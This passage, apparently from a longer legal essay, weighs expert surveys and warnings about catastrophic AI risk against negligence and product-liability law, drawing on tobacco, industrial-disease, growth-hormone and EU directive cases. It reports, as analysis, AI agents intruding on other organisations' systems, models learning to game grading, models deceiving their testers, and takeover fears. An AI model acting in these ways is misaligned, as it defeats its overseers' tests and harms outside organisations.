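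In a 2023 survey, only a small minority of researchers thought a catastrophe likely, but 58% of participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% also agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

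More recent estimates come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute consults regularly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two speeds of progress:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
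|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant to human workers) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts who agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be can still give quite different estimates because they expect progress at different speeds. The panel also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one happened.

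The threshold in this question is roughly 800 million deaths, so the accident in the invented example, which would kill a million people, would not count. The institute also asked about an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median expert thought there was a 62% chance that AI would cause one by 2050. The chance of an accident that killed a million people must lie between these estimates, but they would not help a court much in deciding where.

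A survey from University College London (UCL) seems at first to contradict all this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from AI authors surveyed in June and July 2024. Only about 3% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

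These answers are compatible with the 2023 results. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is already happening. The 3% figure also leaves out some people who fear a catastrophe, since another 4% of answers concerned alignment and control, and "malicious use" could mean anything from online fraud to an engineered virus. The UCL survey is good evidence that catastrophe does not dominate researchers' thinking, but poor evidence that they consider the risk negligible, because they were not asked about that.

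### Wording and non-response

In 2023, Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in their survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already feared extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly object that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they could foresee the future and hides how uncertain they are.

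The results give some support to these critics. Grace and colleagues asked one group about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI advances in general, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is included in the first, so it cannot be more probable. Wording had an even larger effect on predictions about the speed of progress. Participants gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. A court should therefore not treat the 5% median as a measured probability.

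The surveys are also hard to interpret because few researchers responded. About one in seven of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part, and the UCL survey's response rate was 7.6%. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate the survey's robustness because of misunderstandings. But comparing groups by seniority or region cannot show whether people like Dietterich chose not to respond because of their opinions about the risk. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey, found that its respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics and had weaker publication and citation records.

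Self-selection can distort results badly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event on the subject where organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the extinction question. The average answer before the event was about 50%, compared with a mean of 16% among the AI researchers in 2023.

Non-response weakens claims about what most researchers think more than it weakens the claim that a substantial minority is worried. In the 2023 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, those researchers would still be about 5% of everyone invited. In English law, as few as 11 surgeons may be enough to support a defendant, so it would be odd to dismiss a thousand researchers as too few to be heard.

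### Whether developers should slow down

Researchers were split fairly evenly in 2023 over how fast AI should progress. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower, 39% faster and 27% the current speed. In the UCL survey a year later, about four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced models.

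These surveys used different questions and samples, so they do not establish a trend. But the events of 2026 gave researchers reasons to become more cautious. Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports that AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all intruded on other organisations' computer systems within a few months. OpenAI paused some of its training after one incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

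In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They warned of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support work on the technical and political tools needed to slow the whole industry deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

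Grace and colleagues told participants to assume that any change in the pace of AI development would affect all projects equally, but a negligence claim concerns what one company should have done. Someone who favours a coordinated slowdown may think it pointless for one developer to stop while its rivals continue. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind similarly favoured a slower pace in January 2026 but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

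Opposition to a pause is equally weak evidence that the risk is small. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration objects to a pause on the grounds that China would not pause. Someone could make that argument and still believe the race is extremely dangerous. Whether to pause and how large the risk is are also quite different questions from the one in the invented example, which concerns further testing of a single finished model.

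### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed argument against expecting a catastrophe in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI may transform society as much as electricity did. But they expect this to take decades, because a new capability has little effect until organisations build products around it, learn to use them and change how they work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, because people want evidence that a system is reliable before they depend on it.

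Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that before a very capable system could pursue the wrong goal unstoppably and cause a catastrophe, someone would have to give it control over something important, and would be unlikely to do so unless it had already proved reliable in less important work. People can also limit what a system may do without first ensuring that its goals are harmless. Engineers already audit and monitor other dangerous systems, restrict their access and build in ways to shut them down.

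They argue that the chance of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate because there are no past cases and no accepted theory from which to calculate it. They would rather governments make society more resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who may build AI, a restriction they think would concentrate power in a few companies.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued since the early days of ChatGPT that the AI systems people fear are not close to existing. He thinks models that learn mainly from text do not properly understand the physical world and cannot plan well. He also thinks the desire to dominate evolved in social animals and does not follow from intelligence, so engineers need not build it into machines. He expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines.

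Many researchers share parts of this scepticism. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

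In the intrusions of 2026, AI agents entered systems without permission, so it is no longer enough to say that people decide how much power an AI system gets. The intrusions also count against the idea that current models are too limited to act dangerously. A sceptic can reasonably reply that these were familiar kinds of security failure, that people found them, and that companies will now improve their defences, as other industries do after accidents. But this reply depends on the early accidents being small enough to learn from.

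Narayanan and Kapoor rely on monitoring, limited access and evidence of reliability to prevent disasters, so a developer that skipped these precautions could not cite their arguments as reasons to think the danger is remote.

### The warnings of 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models from human feedback. In September 2026 he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November he told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in an interview that month he said he thought a takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause until alignment and security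 were much better.

Christiano's reason is that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people. He fears that models are learning to game the grading. Other researchers can investigate at least part of this by looking for cases where models cheat on tasks and studying whether the habit spreads to other behaviour. It is harder to test whether such a habit would lead to a takeover.

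Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that this was his personal estimate for the next decade and that he considered current models low-risk.

In a lawsuit, that last judgment could matter more than the 10%. Hubinger's evidence might help a developer sued over releasing a current model, but it would also support a claim that a developer should have prepared for the danger before training a much stronger one. Most estimates of catastrophic risk, including those in the surveys, also concern future AI in general rather than any particular model.

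Public estimates from people on both sides are also hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define doom differently. It lists Christiano at 46%. In his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, that was his estimate of the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, so quoting the 46% as his takeover estimate would more than double it.

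### Which experts are relevant

Estimates differ between professions as well as between individuals. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which several groups estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The AI experts presumably knew more about the technology than the superforecasters did, but there was less evidence that they were skilled at assigning probabilities.

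No single profession has all the relevant knowledge. Machine-learning researchers can judge how capable a model is likely to become. Researchers who study deception or loss of control know more about how it might go wrong, while virologists and security engineers can judge whether a given attack would succeed. Predicting how governments and companies would respond requires still other experts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were experts in AI research, not forecasting.

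Employees of the leading companies have the advantage of seeing models before the public does. Academics may be freer to criticise but may know mainly older models. O'Donovan and colleagues also draw on a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed from it.

Security officials may also have relevant views on how much risk is acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, and 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This is closer than most surveys to the question a negligence court asks, because respondents had to weigh the risk against a reason for taking it. But their expertise is in security,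 and the benefit they considered was national advantage, not a company's profit.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. According to Intelligibberish, only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Learning about the arguments might make people worry, or equally, worried people might choose to study them, much as religious believers are more likely to have read their scriptures.

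A court should define the relevant experts separately for each disputed fact. If only the 20 worried experts in the invented example have studied how models deceive their testers, they may be the whole relevant field on that question, even though they are a minority of the 100. They would have no similar advantage in judging whether a deceptive model could kill a million people.

### What makes a minority respectable

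Courts have no settled test for when a minority's warning deserves weight. The nearest American guidance concerns whether a jury may hear scientific evidence at all. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge considers factors such as whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known error rate and how widely the field accepts it. Wide acceptance is not essential, so a minority theory can reach the jury. Similar factors can help decide how seriously a developer should take a warning.

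Competence comes first, but eminence is a poor substitute for knowledge of the particular danger. LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared a Turing Award, yet *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Bengio's estimate of catastrophe at 20% and Hinton's at 10% to 20%, at least a thousand times LeCun's. Their shared award gives no basis for choosing between these estimates.

The number of experts who hold a view helps to exclude eccentrics, since an expert who cannot persuade any competent colleague is more likely to be mistaken. Beyond that, the number matters only if the experts formed their opinions independently. If 20 people work closely together and rely on the same argument, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the argument itself. This is a real concern about researchers who warn of catastrophe, many of whom belong to a small community with shared funders and friends. It also applies to sceptics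 who all repeat one well-known scientist's objections, and to the signatories of a petition.

When experts publish their reasons for a warning, other people can find its flaws before the developer has to act on it. Christiano's argument about training is useful in this way because the developer can check its own models for the behaviour he describes.

A respectable expert should also be able to say what evidence would change her mind. A researcher who treats a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger, and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something, has made her theory impossible to refute. She could avoid this by proposing a test that a deceptive model would probably fail. Likewise, a sceptic who thinks AI is a normal technology should say in advance what sort of incident would show otherwise.

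The forecasting record is the hardest criterion to apply. No one has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, and a year without one would not refute somebody who had put the chance at 10%. Experts can still be judged on nearer-term questions, and many AI researchers have been unreliable on these. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. This gives some credit to people who had expected faster progress, but it doesn't show that they are right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel should eventually provide a better record, because its members also forecast outcomes that will soon be known, such as losses from cybercrime in 2026.

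By these standards, the experts who think the risk is too large to ignore are clearly a respectable group, and on some measures a majority. They are numerous, many of them are competent, and they have published their reasons in detail. Far fewer experts support the claim that a takeover is likely within a few years, and the evidence that would settle it may come too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also meet most of these standards, so a developer that relied on them would be relying on credible experts.

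### Financial and career interests

Developers and their investors could lose a lot of money if the law required developers to delay a model. Employees often hold shares in the company, and a researcher who publicly calls its product dangerous may damage her career. These incentives make reassurance from industry insiders somewhat suspect and their warnings more credible. Jacob Coxon, for example, gave up a job at Anthropic in September 2026 when he warned about the race to build more capable AI.

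But a warning can also serve a company's interests. Saying that a model might be dangerous advertises how powerful it is. Leading companies may benefit from rules that slow or burden their competitors. A developer might sincerely want restraint but hope that its rivals will exercise it instead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin argues that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

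People who study catastrophic risk also have interests at stake, since their grants, jobs and reputations depend partly on others taking the danger seriously. Critics may likewise build careers on their scepticism. LeCun worked for years at Meta, which was developing and releasing large models, and then started a company to pursue a different approach to AI. None of this shows that any of them is wrong or insincere.

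The UCL survey offers some evidence of how much employment affects opinion. Researchers who worked in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worried too much about AI's risks. But Karanam points out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share who named existential risk as their main worry was similar in industry and universities. Interests may therefore explain less of the disagreement than each side tends to suppose. However, more than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey reveals little about the staff of the few leading developers.

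A court would not exclude an expert merely because she had something to gain, but it would ask about her funding and consider whether her reasons held up without her reputation. A developer considering a warning before release can do the same, and should examine the finances of the experts who reassure it just as closely.

### Lessons from the tobacco industry

The tobacco industry showed how a company can buy the appearance of a scientific dispute. By the early 1950s, researchers had published strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. In January 1954 the leading American cigarette companies responded with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it they stressed that experts disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and promised to fund research. The companies then spent decades paying for studies and publicity that made the question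 seem open. "Doubt is our product", an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memorandum.

In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the tobacco companies had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. Their scientists and executives had privately accepted much of what the companies disputed in public.

Some of the scientists they funded had excellent qualifications, and a company could easily have found 11 such scientists. Counting the dissenters would have been useless, because their number partly depended on how much the industry was willing to spend. The dissent also did not change in response to evidence. As studies accumulated, the companies kept asking for more proof without saying what proof would be enough.

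Manufactured dissent is usually meant to reassure people, because reassurance helps sell a dangerous product. But a company might also fund researchers to exaggerate the danger of a rival's model, or a donor might support only researchers who reached frightening conclusions. Dissent alone should carry no weight, and a minority that warns of an AI catastrophe has to meet the same standards as one that denies the risk.

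There is no good evidence that the AI industry invented scepticism about AI catastrophe. Many sceptics work in universities and severely criticise AI companies on other subjects. The industry's public position is also very different from that of the cigarette companies, since several of its leaders have warned of catastrophe. The tobacco litigation still gives courts a good reason to examine a developer's internal documents. If a developer's witnesses testified that the danger was negligible, but its own safety researchers had privately estimated it at 10%, the court would have to ask why the company believed its researchers when it released the model but called witnesses who disagreed with them when it was sued.

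## When a minority warning makes a risk foreseeable

If a developer's own researchers privately put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, their estimate would be evidence of what the developer knew, and it would undermine the testimony of witnesses who called the danger negligible. Courts consider what a defendant knew separately from whether other professionals approved of its conduct, and one well-founded warning may be enough to establish that knowledge.

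Foreseeability also depends on constructive knowledge, meaning what the defendant ought to have known, whether or not it did. The law therefore treats a developer as knowing about a warning it never read if a reasonable developer would have read it.

A foreseeable risk may turn out not to exist. Suppose a chemist reports that a factory's new solvent may cause cancer. From then on the owner can foresee that possibility, even if later studies show that the solvent doesn't cause cancer. The report also doesn't settle what the owner should do. In *Doherty v Rugby Joinery* (2004), a case about vibration injuries, Lady Justice Hale distinguished between holding that a reasonable employer should have been aware of a risk and holding that it should have taken certain steps. A minority of experts can often establish that someone should have been aware of a risk without coming close to proving that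 they should have taken a particular precaution.

### The duty to keep up with developing knowledge

English judges worked out most of the law on this subject in claims by injured workers. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), a man had died of cancer after years of contact with mineral oil at work. The factory's doctor knew that the oil could cause this cancer, but he neither warned the workers nor arranged regular examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick found the company liable. Both sides in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011, still accepted his statement of an employer's duty.

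Under Swanwick's test, an employer must act as a reasonable and prudent employer would, taking "positive thought" for his workers' safety given what he knows or ought to know. He may follow a general practice that has long caused no mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be "clearly bad". Where knowledge is developing, he has to stay reasonably up to date and act on what he learns without undue delay. If he knows more about the risks than the average employer, he may have to take more than the average precautions. How much more depends on weighing the risk against the cost and likely effect of the precautions.

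*Stokes* concerned an employer, who plainly owes workers a duty of care, so a court would have to extend it by analogy to a developer and the strangers it might harm. But Swanwick's reasoning about knowledge does not seem to depend on an employment contract. A developer would also find it hard to rely on a practice long followed without mishap, because each new model can do things earlier ones could not.

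Mr Justice Mustill added a qualification in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), where shipyard workers had lost their hearing. He said that other firms' practices affect the standard an employer must meet, including how much initiative it must show in seeking out facts that are not obvious. The employer must keep up to date, but courts should be "slow to blame him for not ploughing a lone furrow". This helps a developer whose competitors also didn't look for the risk, although Mustill also said that an employer is not excused simply because others are just as negligent.

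### Official guidance and better-informed companies

*Baker* shows how far a defendant can continue to accept a known risk. Mrs Baker started work in a knitting factory in 1971 and spent 18 years in noise averaging about 85 decibels over an eight-hour day, which left her with slight hearing loss. In 1972 the Department of Employment published a Code of Practice setting a limit of 90 decibels. (The scale is logarithmic, and each extra 3 decibels doubles the sound energy.) The Code stated that this limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk, because some people's hearing is more vulnerable. By 1976, published tables allowed an expert to estimate how many workers would be harmed at lower levels.

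The risk to workers like Mrs Baker was therefore foreseeable for most of the time she was exposed to it. The courts disagreed about how long her employer could treat it as acceptable. The trial judge thought that an average employer could rely on the Code until a 1987 consultation document made the terms of a stricter European directive generally known, and he allowed two years after that to introduce protection. But two larger groups, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood the danger by the beginning of 1983, so he gave them an earlier date. The Supreme Court restored his decision by three votes to two, according to its official summary.

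| Who decided | Average employer liable in negligence from | Courtaulds and Pretty Polly liable from |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge, restored by the Supreme Court | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, dissenting | Late 1970s | Late 1970s |

Lord Dyson, in the majority, stressed that an expert committee had prepared the Code carefully and that its guidance was official and clear. Lord Kerr replied that the Code also stated that 90 decibels was not safe for everyone, without saying how many workers would suffer or how badly. He thought a prudent employer would therefore have tried to find out. In the majority's view, average employers were not in breach for failing to ask which of their workers were at risk and how great the risk was.

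A developer would need official guidance of similar quality to benefit from this. Dyson gave examples of codes that would not protect a defendant: one weakened by heavy lobbying from interested parties, one in a field where apathy and fatalism prevailed, and one that had failed to keep up with the science. Each of these criticisms could plausibly apply to an AI safety standard, particularly if developers helped to write it or if it predates the model.

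The judges in the majority also disagreed about the better-informed companies. Lord Mance pointed out that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had discovered no new facts, but had read the same published material as everyone else and taken a stricter view of what to do about it. He thought it wrong to blame them for "ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough", though he accepted that a company should do more if its extra resources or diligence produce new knowledge. Lord Dyson thought it was enough that they had realised the official limit was no longer acceptable. Mance's view did not attract a majority, so the two companies remained in a special category.

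The difference between Mance and Dyson matters to a developer when its staff are alarmed by published research that its competitors have also read. Under Dyson's approach, but not Mance's, the staff's conclusion can raise the standard the company must meet. If the company's own tests reveal something new, both approaches support a higher standard.

### Hindsight and the first warning

Whether a risk was foreseeable has to be judged by what was known at the time, as the Court of Appeal's decision in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) illustrates. In October 1947, two men had minor operations under spinal anaesthetic on the same day at a hospital in Chesterfield, and both permanently lost the use of their legs. The hospital had stored the sealed glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to prevent infection. Phenol had seeped into two ampoules through cracks too fine to see, and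 the anaesthetist, Dr Graham, injected the contaminated anaesthetic into the patients' spines.

Dr Graham knew that phenol leaking through a crack would be a "terribly serious danger", and he inspected every ampoule for cracks. But neither he nor other competent anaesthetists knew that phenol could pass through an invisible crack. A textbook by Professor Macintosh first drew British doctors' attention to this risk in 1951, four years after the accident. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles," and the court found no negligence.

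Developers could use *Roe* to argue that knowing in general terms that AI may be dangerous is not the same as knowing how a particular model will fail. The argument is weaker when a developer knew that its model might deceive its testers but relied on a test that a deceptive model could pass. Unlike Dr Graham, who had no reason to doubt his inspection, that developer would already know the weakness in its own.

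The textbook told doctors never to keep ampoules of local anaesthetic in alcohol or spirit, a common practice that it called "probably responsible" for some cases of paralysis. Denning also said that hospitals that ignored this warning and continued the practice after 1951 could not complain if a court found them negligent. His remark was not necessary to the decision, so it does not bind later courts. But it suggests that one authoritative warning can be enough, even if its author is uncertain, at least where the dangerous practice is easy to give up.

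A less prominent warning may not make a risk foreseeable. In *Crawford v Charing Cross Hospital* (1953), a patient lost the use of an arm because of its position during an operation. An article in *The Lancet* had warned of this danger, but the anaesthetist had not read it. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because doctors cannot be expected to read every article, but it said that ignoring a series of warnings might well be evidence of negligence. A large AI developer has a weaker excuse than a busy anaesthetist for missing an article, because it can employ people to read the research.

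### The human growth hormone litigation

The closest historical comparison is a British case about a warning that came before the disaster. Between 1959 and 1985, doctors gave nearly 2,000 children with stunted growth a hormone extracted from the pituitary glands of dead people. The Medical Research Council (MRC) ran the programme as a clinical trial until 1 July 1977, when the Department of Health took it over.

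The warning came from Alan Dickinson, a veterinary scientist at the Agricultural Research Council who studied scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep. In October 1976 he telephoned the MRC to say that the hormone might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a similar disease in humans. According to the BMJ's *Growth hormone deaths blamed on MRC and DoH* (1996), he followed up in February 1977 with a letter suggesting four ways to make the hormone safer. Officials never acted on two of them and only partly carried out a third. The fourth, to stop using glands from people who had had dementia, did not take effect until 1980.

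The MRC consulted two virologists, but only in December 1977, fourteen months after the telephone call. One of them, Professor Peter Wildy, replied that any clinician using the hormone must know of the "gruesome possibilities and their imponderable probabilities". The scientists who oversaw the hormone's manufacture heard about this, but the committee of clinicians did not, and the judge found that officials had deliberately kept it from them. One member of that committee, a professor of paediatric endocrinology, testified that he first saw the letters from Dickinson and the virologists because of the trial, and that they appalled him.

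The programme continued until 1985, when the first deaths from CJD came to light. Families sued, and Mr Justice Morland gave judgment in July 1996. Roberts (1996) summarises his findings in *CJD -- human growth hormone judgement*, a note circulated within the Department of Health on the day of the ruling. The judge found that the MRC's staff had reacted well at first but then showed a negligent lack of urgency. He also found that medical and scientific staff at the department had kept the risk from the relevant committees, hoping it would never materialise. The negligence lay in failing, early in 1977, to reconsider the whole programme openly and with all the relevant information.

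The BMJ reported that both the MRC and the department were liable. According to Roberts's note and the health minister's later account to Parliament, in Hansard (1998), only the department was. The department was responsible for the programme by the date when the judge thought new treatment should have stopped.

Whether a family could recover damages depended on what a proper reappraisal would have achieved. Morland thought that clinicians who had received the warning would not have started new patients on the hormone after 1 July 1977, but could legitimately have continued treating existing ones. His first ruling therefore covered only patients who began treatment after that date. After an appeal, he reconsidered the claims of patients who had begun treatment before the date and continued after it, and in 1998 he allowed them if the patients had received at least half their treatment after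 the date with hormone prepared by one of the methods in question. Some patients who had not developed CJD also recovered damages, for psychiatric illness caused by knowing that they might. Alison Lay's family received nothing. She had begun treatment in 1972, and in 1985 she became the first person in Britain to die of CJD from the hormone.

When Dickinson telephoned, nobody had identified a patient who had caught CJD from the hormone, and even a year later Wildy could not say how probable such an infection was. For the court, it was enough that a competent scientist had described a plausible way for the treatment to kill people and that the officials in charge knew of his warning. The court did not need proof that the danger was real, or a majority of doctors who believed in it.

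The comparison with AI has limits. The department was giving children a medical treatment, so its responsibility to them was much clearer than a developer's responsibility to strangers. Dickinson also reasoned from a related disease that scientists could already transmit between animals. Someone who warns that a model will escape human control has less direct evidence, though the gap has narrowed since AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026. A developer might point out that Dickinson's fourth suggestion was simple and specific, whereas many warnings about AI don't include a suggestion like that.

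### The duty to investigate a credible warning

Taken with *Stokes*, the growth hormone case is good authority for a duty to investigate a credible warning, which is less demanding than a duty to act as if the warning were true. The department would probably have escaped liability if it had shown Dickinson's letter to the clinicians, asked the virologists promptly and reached a defensible decision, even if that decision had turned out badly. Morland accepted that a fully informed clinician could have kept treating existing patients with the hormone, which later killed some of them.

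This is consistent with *Adams*, where the council had not thought about its window locks but was not liable, because careful people had made the same choice. In the growth hormone case, by contrast, the judge found that a proper reappraisal would have changed the decision for new patients. A failure to investigate leads to liability when investigating would have led the defendant to do something that prevented the harm, and claimants may find this difficult to prove against a developer.

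What counts as an adequate investigation depends on the warning, but the failures of 1976 and 1977 indicate a minimum. The developer should promptly pass the warning to people who understand the subject and are free to agree with it. It should also tell whoever decides on the release, including any outside safety committee, without omitting the unwelcome parts. If the critic has proposed an easy precaution, the developer needs a reason for not adopting it during the inquiry. The developer should finish the inquiry before taking any irreversible step.

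The developer in the invented example never asked the 20 worried experts for their reasons, although asking would have taken almost no effort. If the 20 had described a specific flaw in the existing tests, the developer would have had to answer the objection or find out whether the flaw mattered. If they had expressed only a general unease, the developer could have recorded this and relied on the 80 with much more confidence. In either case the accident was foreseeable, because even the 80 accepted that it might happen. The minority's warning gave the developer a reason to check whether the majority had underestimated the risk.

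### Isolated opinions in product liability

Product liability law gives a minority opinion greater weight. Under the European Product Liability Directive of 1985, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product even if it took every care. It has a defence, known as the development risks defence, if the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it supplied the product did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

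The United Kingdom worded the defence differently when it implemented the directive in its Consumer Protection Act 1987. Under the Act, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission thought this brought back a test of reasonable conduct, and took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95).

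Giuseppe Tesauro, the advocate general who advised the court, argued that a producer cannot use the defence if even one isolated scientific opinion holds that the product may be dangerous, because the risk is then no longer unforeseeable. He observed that the scientific community sometimes dismisses a discovery at first and later accepts it almost unanimously. He therefore took the state of knowledge to be the most advanced research at the time, not the majority's opinion. He made an exception for knowledge that the producer had no real chance of finding, such as a study by a researcher in Manchuria that appears only in a local Chinese-language journal.

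An advocate general's opinion does not bind the court. In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the judges agreed with Tesauro that the test is objective and includes the most advanced level of knowledge, whatever the producer's industry normally does. They also held that this knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. They did not repeat his statement about a single isolated opinion. The United Kingdom won because the Commission had not shown that British courts would interpret the Act inconsistently with the directive.

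The two approaches usually lead to the same result, since a minority often does the most advanced research. They could differ over an isolated opinion with little evidence behind it. A respected scientist's published hunch might defeat the defence under Tesauro's wording, while under the court's a producer could argue that a hunch is not yet knowledge. The court's version is better for AI because it focuses on the research rather than on whether a dissenter exists, and someone has predicted almost every imaginable AI disaster.

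The defence may offer little protection once a risk is known. In an English case reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued under the 1987 Act rather than in negligence. For part of the period, no test could identify which bags of blood carried the virus. The judge nevertheless held in 2001 that the defence was unavailable, because the suppliers knew that some bags would be infected. By analogy, a developer that knew some models concealed dangerous behaviour could not escape liability by proving that no existing test would have revealed it in a particular model.

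### The new EU directive

Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive. It will apply to products that a company places on the market or puts into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", but the *Official Journal of the European Union*'s *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December 2026". The directive will not govern claims under English law because the United Kingdom has left the European Union.

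The directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, according to the European Parliament's summary, while American claimants still face doubt on this point. A victim must still prove that the software was defective, which broadly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. A model that attacks a hospital's computers without being told to is very probably defective, but one that carries out a criminal's instructions is not necessarily so. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

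The directive keeps the development risks defence but lets member states exclude it in some circumstances. It also takes account of what became discoverable while the product was still within the manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers and continues to update it may therefore lose the defence because of research published after the release. A company that has published its model's weights could argue that its control ended when it published them. As with the English rules on misuse, the law may be stricter with a developer that kept the ability to fix its model.

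In a negligence claim, a minority's evidence makes the risk foreseeable, and the court then asks whether the developer responded reasonably. In a claim under the directive, that evidence can deprive the developer of a defence, and reasonable care will not then protect it from liability. Tesauro's remarks concern the directive, so they are poor authority for saying that a developer is careless whenever it disagrees with one expert.

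### What developers already know

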